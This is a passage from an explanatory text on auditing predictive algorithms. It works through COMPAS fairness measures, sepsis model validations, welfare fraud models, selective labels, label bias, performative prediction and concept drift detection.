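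COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Here a false positive is someone who scored 5 or above but wasn't arrested again within two years. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
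|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders labelled low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk label. The average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps in false-positive and true-positive rates, is about 21 percentage points.

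ProPublica also wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61 per cent of the time. That figure is the positive predictive value for all defendants. The same counts give an accuracy of 65 per cent.

A flaw in the data affected some of these figures. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists left out people with less than two years of follow-up only if they hadn't reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. It had little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from those who did. But it distorted the positive predictive value, which depends on the proportion of people who reoffended.

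By its own description, ProPublica had COMPAS scores that the sheriff's office had already recorded and outcomes it collected itself. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, told ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the specific calculations secret. ProPublica also lacked the training data, though that hardly matters for measuring errors, because new defendants are a fairer test than the records a model learned from. Hartmann and colleagues write in their 2024 survey that ProPublica had the model, the training data and the outcomes, which would be full outcome access, but ProPublica's description doesn't support this.

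### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same thing for both races, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that label reoffended. This criterion, equal positive predictive values, is called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS, using a related criterion they called calibration, which requires Black and white defendants with the same score to reoffend at the same rate. This is weaker than the calibration described above, because a COMPAS score of 7 doesn't represent any particular probability.

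Both sides had their facts broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to confirm that COMPAS was approximately calibrated in this sense and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones. She also confirmed that its error rates were unequal, and showed that the two findings were connected. If p is the share of a group who reoffend and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

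FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, the model correctly labels N × p × TPR as higher risk. For each of these, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others as higher risk. The false positive rate is the total number of these wrong labels divided by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend.

Suppose COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 61 per cent and a true positive rate of 60 per cent for both races. With base rates (the shares who reoffend) of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, the formula gives false positive rates of 40 and 25 per cent. The difference in base rates alone produces this gap of 15 points, compared with the 21 points ProPublica found. The developer could close the 15-point gap only by letting the true positive rates or the predictive values differ.

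Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that only scores of 8 to 10 should count as high risk. But ProPublica found that the imbalance persisted at that cut-off, where Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They wanted a risk score to meet three conditions:

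- It is calibrated within each group, in the stronger sense that a score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The reason these conflict takes only a little algebra. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Rearranged, this is:

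b = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − a)

If a and b are the same for both groups but p isn't, the equation can hold for both only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means perfect prediction. So the three conditions are compatible only if the model never errs or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet all three only if the data are close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same conflict.

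Neither theorem shows which measure matters most. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the harm depends on how courts use the scores. If every higher-risk label added 10 months to a sentence, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants (10 months times the 21-point gap in false positive rates). If the label instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would mean that Black defendants who didn't need the help were more likely to get it than white defendants who didn't need it.

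A lender also can't use the theorems to justify every gap in error rates. If 280 of the 400 people in the lender's group B would repay, the base rate is 70 per cent in both groups and the positive predictive values are almost equal. The theorems don't require the true positive rates to differ in this case, yet they are 80 and 54 per cent. The lender would have to look for another cause, such as data that are less informative about applicants from group B. If only 200 would repay, the base rates are 70 and 50 per cent, and the error rates must differ somewhat as long as the predictive values stay equal. An auditor needs the actual outcomes to know whether the lender can attribute some of the gap to different base rates.

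### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

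*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others, compared the model's predictions with actual outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis, a true positive rate (sensitivity) of 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model added little to what doctors already knew, since only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by doctors.

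According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do first, and that a higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms. The threshold defence is weak because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

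Epic and Singh's team also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of American health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. He says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically useful one.

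The timing of the predictions matters a great deal. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the results in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUC | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
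| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than guessing. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. Some of the drop may also be because the model has less information early in a stay. But a hospital that saw only the AUC of 0.87 would have badly overestimated how much warning the model could give.

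Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model that combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, and 95 had the new one.

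False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60 per cent figure also somewhat overstates the share of cases caught. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of cases, so the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there. The researchers also compared the AUC across age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no sign of a separate bias.

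These results come from hospitals where doctors could see the alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

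The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from very sick patients. Among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. Auditors who report a single AUC should therefore specify the patients, predictions and outcome definition it covers.

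### Fraud checks on welfare applicants

Governments also use models to decide whose benefits to investigate. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam, whose model often labelled immigrants as likely fraudsters. Besides having outcome access, the auditors there could change the model's parameters and knew its training objective.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation based on the model and the results of the city's tests. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city reweighted the training data, which largely removed the gap in its tests on past cases. But when the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, it was more likely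 to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

The city learns whether an application contains a mistake only by investigating it, so the error rates are most reliable for the people it chose to investigate. A short trial also produces few cases in each group, so some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

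### Competitor models

An auditor who has the actual outcomes can also train a competitor model on data about the same people and see whether it predicts better. Koshiyama and colleagues list such "baseline or competitor models" among the uses of outcome access. A competitor learns to predict the outcomes, y, rather than the audited model's outputs as a surrogate does, so it may disagree with the audited model about many individuals. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor tests both models on people whose records weren't used to train the competitor.

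An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is to give everyone the same answer. If 280 of the 400 people in the lender's group B would repay, approving all of them would be right 70 per cent of the time, while the lender's model is right only 65 per cent of the time. The model may still be useful, because a default may cost the lender much more than a missed customer. Approving everyone instead of using the model would bring in 130 more good borrowers but also 110 more defaults. For COMPAS, predicting that nobody in ProPublica's data would reoffend gives an accuracy of 55 per cent, and the scores improved on that by about 10 points.

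In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a stronger baseline. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, on the Broward County data using only each defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, whose questionnaire has 137 questions. A version with seven inputs did no better. They also showed short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online, who had no particular expertise. Individually, these people were right about 62 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of their answers was right 67 per cent of the time.

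This is good evidence that, for these defendants and at this cut-off, the rest of the questionnaire did not visibly improve COMPAS's accuracy. A court that pays for the scores, or accepts their secrecy for the sake of accuracy, could reasonably ask the company what benefit they provide. The difference of one or two points is too small to show that the simple formula is better, and the formula had the advantage of being fitted to Broward County's own records.

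The match doesn't reveal how COMPAS works, so it can't settle the dispute over how the scores depend on age. It also doesn't show that the simple formula is fair. The simple formula had a similar racial gap in false positive rates even though race wasn't an input, as expected from Chouldechova's formula when base rates differ and predictive values are close.

It is also possible that all these methods are near the limit of what anyone can predict from such records, so no competing model would do much better. An auditor can show that the original model could improve by finding a more accurate one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that improvement is impossible. Auditors can also use competing models to test a company's justification for unequal treatment. If a lender says it can't predict repayment accurately without an impact ratio as low as its current 0.67, an auditor could look for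 a model that predicts repayment equally well and approves more people from group B. Finding one would weaken the lender's claim, provided that the recorded outcomes are a fair measure of who would repay.

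## Missing and mismeasured outcomes

An auditor could calculate the error rates of the lender's model because the lender had once made loans to all 1,000 applicants as an experiment. The auditor also had to assume that repayment was the right outcome to measure and that the model's score didn't affect whether a borrower repaid. Any verdict based on outcomes depends on assumptions like these, which are often false in practice.

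### Loans that nobody made

The lender would normally know about repayment only for the 160 group B applicants the model approves, of whom 150 repay. Its records would be the same whether 50 or 130 of the 240 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the true positive rate was 75 or 54 per cent.

Because 94 per cent of approved applicants repay, the auditor can work out that the model's accuracy for group B is between 38 and 98 per cent. But the outcomes add little to the training inputs when the auditor wants to know whether the model turns away good borrowers.

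Error rates calculated from this file would make the model appear to treat the two groups identically. Everyone with a recorded outcome got a loan, so the true and false positive rates are both 100 per cent for each group. Selection rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, but they can be calculated only if the lender kept the refused applications.

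*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). Its example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. He could easily check the model when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, because they had recorded what happened, but he had no outcomes for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

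Checks on whether a lender was right to refuse applicants can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, built a scorecard from approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the study took as a sign that the rejections were based on genuine credit risk. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the scorecard matches the earlier decisions, which is weak evidence that either was right.

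### Lenient judges and random loans

When several people make the same kind of decision, the lenient ones approve some cases that the stricter ones would have refused, so an auditor can see how those cases turned out. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so its judges see similar defendants. One judge released 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter judge released 70, of whom ten failed to return to court. To test a model, the auditor takes the lenient judge's 90 and has the model choose the 20 riskiest to detain. If only six of the remaining 70 failed to return, the model has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

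The auditor doesn't have to guess what a detained defendant would have done, because all 90 outcomes are on record. But the method can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge. It also counts the lenient judge's other ten defendants as detained, although the model might have released some of them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used similar differences between judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City.

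Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated what share of white and Black defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if New York's judges had released everyone. They had 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts had assigned almost at random to 268 judges. For each judge, they calculated this share among the defendants of each race whom the judge had released. They plotted these shares against the judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. The resulting estimates were 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants.

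They tested their own risk algorithm, trained on released defendants without using race. They extrapolated again to estimate the share of defendants who would misbehave but whom the algorithm would release, which was 22.6 per cent for white defendants and 21.3 per cent for Black defendants. Dividing these figures by the previous pair shows that the algorithm would release 65 per cent of the white defendants who would misbehave, compared with 49 per cent of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who wouldn't misbehave, the racial gap in release rates was too small to distinguish from zero.

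Overall, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate from released defendants alone would have been only 1.2 points lower, perhaps because judges released 73 per cent of defendants and so most outcomes were known. The error could be larger for a lender that refuses most applicants.

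Extrapolating in this way requires many decision-makers, cases assigned to them almost at random, and at least some decision-makers who approve almost everyone. A bank that applies one model with one cut-off has no lenient officers, but it could lend to a random sample of the applicants its model refuses. If it lends to 60 of the 240 refused applicants in group B and 33 repay, the auditor can estimate that about 132 of the 240 would have repaid, give or take 26. The true positive rate is then between about 49 and 59 per cent, which rules out 75 per cent. The other 27 borrowers default, which hurts them as well as the bank. Courts could hardly use this method, because it would mean releasing dangerous defendants at random.

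Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose a less risky experiment that randomises whether the human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. A human still decides every case. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. With another 1,000 applicants, officers who see the AI's advice approve 620, of whom 570 repay and 50 default. Because applicants were assigned at random, each group should include about the same number of people who would repay. The advised officers must therefore have refused about 30 fewer good borrowers and 10 more bad ones, making about 40 more correct decisions in total, even though nobody knows what each refused applicant would have done.

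The same trial can't show exactly how well the AI would do on its own, because the AI might approve people whom the officers refused. The auditor can only calculate a best and a worst case. D'Amour explains that the gap between them depends on how many such people there are. Applicants whom both the AI and the officers would refuse don't affect the comparison, since the two decisions are either both right or both wrong.

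Suppose officers have decided on 400 loan applications, and a new model would approve 40 people they refused. Each of the 40 could count for or against the model, so the difference in accuracy could fall anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. The data may still show that the model is no more accurate than the officers. If it would also refuse 80 people whom the officers approved, and 60 of those repaid, it makes 40 fewer correct decisions than they did on that group. It would draw level overall only if all 40 of its new borrowers repaid. Data from both halves of a randomised trial can narrow the range further than a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker alone.

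### Health costs as a measure of illness

An auditor with an outcome for every case can still reach the wrong conclusion if the outcome measures the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one. Patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, and doctors helped decide about those from the 55th to the 96th.

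The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with 26 per cent more chronic illnesses on average around the 97th percentile of risk scores. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those receiving extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise that to 46.5 per cent.

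An auditor who only compared predictions with recorded costs could easily miss this bias. If two equally ill patients, one Black and one white, will cost $6,000 and $8,000 to treat, a model that predicts both figures exactly makes no errors but ranks the Black patient lower for help. Improving a cost model's accuracy would only make it reproduce the difference in spending more closely. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they had separate evidence about patients' health, including signs of uncontrolled illness.

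Researchers call this kind of systematic error in recorded outcomes label bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls it "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could be real or could come from how people recorded the outcome. Comparing one outcome with another, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, can sometimes help. In other cases, an auditor may need to have experts review a sample of the records or to run an experiment.

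### Arrests and detected fraud

Tests of reoffending scores, including ProPublica's test of COMPAS, have a similar weakness, because the available records usually show arrests rather than offences. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and others get arrested for crimes they didn't commit.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 people released from custody, and 300 in each commit another crime. Police arrest 240 of the offenders in the heavily patrolled district but only 120 in the other. A model that flagged exactly the 600 offenders would be perfect. Yet an auditor using arrests as the outcome would calculate a false positive rate of 8 per cent in the heavily patrolled district and 20 per cent in the other, and might report a bias against the second. A model that flagged only the 360 people later arrested would seem flawless, although it would miss 60 offenders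 in the first district and 180 in the second.

According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, adding inputs that improve predictions of arrest can make predictions of crime less accurate. For example, a person's address might be a weak predictor of whether they will offend but a strong predictor of how many police officers are nearby. So if an auditor trains a competitor model that predicts arrests better than the original, the competitor may just be better at predicting where the police patrol.

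A benefits office finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants in each of two groups commit fraud, and the office investigates a random 20 per cent of one group and a random 5 per cent of the other. If investigators detect every fraud in the files they open, and the office records all other claims as honest, the recorded fraud rates are 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the different rates of investigation.

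The auditor can fix this by leaving out the uninvestigated claims, which gives the correct rate of 5 per cent for both groups. But if caseworkers had investigated the claims that looked suspicious to them, the remaining claims would no longer represent everyone, and the auditor would again face the problem of selective labels. Hospitals make the same error of treating unchecked cases as negative when they record untested patients as not having a disease.

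### Predictions that change what happens

A model may also affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of a medical crisis. A doctor sees the warning and prevents the crisis by treating her, so she appears in the hospital's records as a false positive. If 80 of 100 flagged patients would have had a crisis and treatment prevents 60 of those, the model's positive predictive value falls from 80 to 20 per cent. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. Retraining the model on these records may make it rate such patients as low-risk.

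Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but 20 per cent would default at a higher rate because the payments are harder to meet. If the bank's model predicts 10 per cent, the bank charges the ordinary rate and 10 per cent default. With a different model that predicts 20 per cent, the bank charges the higher rate and 20 per cent default. Either model would be perfectly calibrated when used, so an auditor who saw only that model in use would find nothing wrong with it.

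Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this subject its name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Developers usually look for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed population of cases. Here the population depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(f) and define the performative risk of f as:

PR(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D(f)

A model is performatively stable if it fits the cases that result from its own use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model.

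Both credit models are stable. Under squared error, the one that predicts 10 per cent has a performative risk of 0.09, against 0.16 for the other, so it is better by this measure. It also leaves fewer people in default. The auditor would have to compare the two in use to learn this. Performative risk measures only how well a model predicts the outcomes that follow its use, so a low figure doesn't mean that those outcomes are good for the people concerned.

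In Ben-Michael and colleagues' notation, Y(d) is the outcome that would follow decision d. The hospital's model is supposed to predict Y(untreated), but a treated patient's record contains Y(treated). Hospitals can reduce this problem by running the model without showing anyone its scores, as those in the Mass General Brigham system did with the sepsis model. This removes only the model's influence on treatment, because doctors still treat patients on their own judgement.

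A hospital could also show the alerts for only a randomly chosen half of its patients. It could then measure how accurate the predictions are for the other half, where nobody acts on them, and compare the number of crises in the two halves to learn whether the alerts help. Withholding the alerts becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that they do.

### Recent methods for incomplete outcomes

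Much of the recent work on selective labels is about what an auditor can conclude without knowing the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that a system may appear to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for appropriate accuracy only because the company measured accuracy on cases with known outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups. They check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current model efficient, meaning that no alternative is at least as fair and at least as accurate for each group, and better on at least one of these three measures. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They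 have not yet published an application to real data.

An auditor can often draw stronger conclusions by assuming a limit on how much the missing cases differ from the observed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses such a limit to derive bounds on true and false positive rates, among other measures. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) expresses the limit as a number, Γ. For people with the same recorded facts, the odds of an outcome among the hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among the observed ones, so a Γ of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. If 80 per cent of borrowers with a certain profile repay, their odds of repaying are 4 to 1. With a Γ of 2, the odds for refused applicants with that profile are between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, so between 67 and 89 per cent of them would have repaid.

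The data can't show what Γ should be. The method also needs some approved applicants of every kind, which a bank with a strict cut-off doesn't have.

Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 loan applications made to the American company LendingClub in 2012, of which only 14 per cent had known repayment outcomes. The test compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5 per cent of cases. On approved loans alone, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest error, at 0.661. Over all applicants, with Γ set to 1, its estimated error was the highest of the three, at 0.813, and a boosted-tree model had the lowest, at 0.733. The estimates for all applicants rely heavily on extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660 got a loan.

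Mansouri tested the method on real loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55 per cent of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with a true Γ of 3. An auditor who wrongly assumed that Γ was 1 would have ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 rankings wrong. With Γ set to 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. But the estimated ranges for each model's error contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, until Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling error.

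When Mansouri revealed about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes, picking the most informative cases removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 16 per cent for picking at random. Somebody could look up the real outcomes of these loans, but a refused applicant has no outcome to recover.

Lenders have long used techniques called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. One approach needs a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but is unrelated to the lending decision once the other recorded facts and repayment itself are taken into account. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any fact that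 helps.

Better outcome estimates can also improve the model. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) returns to New York's bail judges and uses their near-random assignment to correct for the missing outcomes. The resulting algorithms eliminated the racial disparity among defendants with the same potential for misconduct and made more accurate predictions.

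Biased labels are harder to deal with, because nothing in the dataset marks them as wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small proportion of a disadvantaged group's training labels could worsen the gap in true positive rates. Fairly weak label bias could leave the group worse off than if the developer had excluded it from the training data.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) audits medical and other images for labelling errors without a set of correct labels. The audit identified the group with more errors when the bias was moderate, but the signal weakened when the bias affected most of a group's labels, because the errors then become hard to distinguish from a real pattern in the images. Its scores indicate possible bias but don't estimate how many labels are wrong. To confirm bias directly, an auditor still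 needs a small set of correctly labelled cases.

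## Concept drift

Even complete and accurate outcomes go out of date. Suppose a lender trains its model on the records of people who borrowed several years ago. An auditor who tests the model on the same records measures how well it predicted whether those people would default. If a recession has since made self-employed borrowers more likely to default, the old records won't show it.

To see what can change, write the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as two factors:

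P(x,y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes the mix of applicants, and P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for an applicant with facts x. Suppose 80 per cent of the lender's applicants are employees and the rest are self-employed. If 90 per cent of the employees and 70 per cent of the self-employed would repay, then 86 per cent of all applicants would repay.

If the self-employed share of applicants grows to 50 per cent, the overall repayment rate falls to 80 per cent, although each kind of applicant is as reliable as before. This change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which would occur if the mix stayed the same but only half of the self-employed would now repay, lowering the overall rate to 82 per cent. In a third case, P(x) and P(y|x) both stay the same but the provider changes the model, so an application that scored 0.81 in March scores 0.74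 in June and falls below the lender's cut-off of 0.75.

| What changed | Repeating the same queries | Comparing current inputs with old ones | Comparing predictions with current outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants, P(x) | No sign | Reveals it | May show more or fewer errors |
| How outcomes depend on inputs, P(y\|x) | No sign | No sign | Reveals it, given enough outcomes |
| The model, f | Reveals it | No sign | May show more or fewer errors |

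Terms vary. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x,y), and calls the first two cases virtual and real drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the people who have it look the same as before, and gives seasonal flu as an example. If 80 per cent of people with flu have a cough and 20 per cent of other people do, a rise in flu from 5 to 10 per cent of patients raises the chance that a coughing patient has it from 17 to 31 per cent. So label shift usually changes both P(x) and P(y|x), even though the disease itself hasn't changed.

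### Two worlds with the same inputs

An auditor without current outcomes can't detect a change in P(y|x) alone, and the proof is short. Imagine two worlds in which the same people apply to the same lender and the same model scores them. In the first world, 70 per cent of the self-employed applicants would repay, and in the second only 50 per cent would. Let T be any alarm that depends only on the inputs, the model's predictions and any extra queries the auditor makes. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so:

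Pr(T sounds | first world) = Pr(T sounds | second world)

If the data available without outcomes look the same whether or not repayment has collapsed, an alarm based on those data is equally likely to sound in both cases. An alarm with a 5 per cent chance of sounding when nothing is wrong therefore has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting the collapse. More data of the same kind or a better statistic won't help. The auditor needs outcomes, or an assumption that rules out one of the two cases.

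Solozobov (2026) makes the same argument in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* and illustrates it with 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 2008 to 2018. He trained a model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on its inputs and scores for each later year. Then he reversed the recorded outcomes of 3 per cent of loans in 2009, rising to 25 per cent from 2013. The monitors' readings did not change, and could not have, because the monitors do not use the outcomes. The test therefore confirms that the program worked as intended but adds no evidence for the theorem.

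Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept drift. By his own argument, it can't when only P(y|x) has changed, because disagreement between fixed models also depends only on the inputs. It could work if somebody had retrained one of the models on recent outcomes, but then the auditor would be using outcomes after all.

Error monitors also miss some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a shift in the inputs that leaves P(y|x) unchanged and moves the average outcome by exactly the amount the old relationship predicts. A monitor that checks whether new errors look like old ones does not detect this change in the population. Solozobov cites this as a formal account of undetectable concept drift, but concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which this example holds fixed.

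### The drift detection method

If outcomes do arrive, the auditor can watch the error rate. The best-known procedure comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It handles one case at a time, in four steps:

1. After the i-th outcome, calculate the share of predictions so far that were wrong, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
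3. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing the new cases.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the cases stored since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made 50 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions, and this is its best point so far. Then p_min is 5 per cent and s_min is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.69 per cent. The warning comes when the running error rate plus its standard error reaches 6.4 per cent, and the alarm when it reaches about 7.1 per cent.

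If the true error rate then rises to 8 per cent, the model will have made about 130 mistakes in 2,000 predictions after 1,000 more outcomes. The running error rate will be 6.5 per cent and its standard error 0.55 per cent. Their sum, 7.05 per cent, is just below the alarm threshold. The auditor should therefore expect the warning after about 330 further outcomes and the alarm after slightly more than 1,000, though chance could make either come sooner or later.

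Detection is slow because the running rate includes every case since the start, so old successes dilute new failures. A longer good record delays detection further. If the model had made 10,000 predictions with 5 per cent errors before the change, the alarm would need about 1,700 further outcomes, even though the threshold would be stricter. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes two successors that address this. One discards old cases, and the other compares the error rate in a recent window with the lowest rate seen so far.

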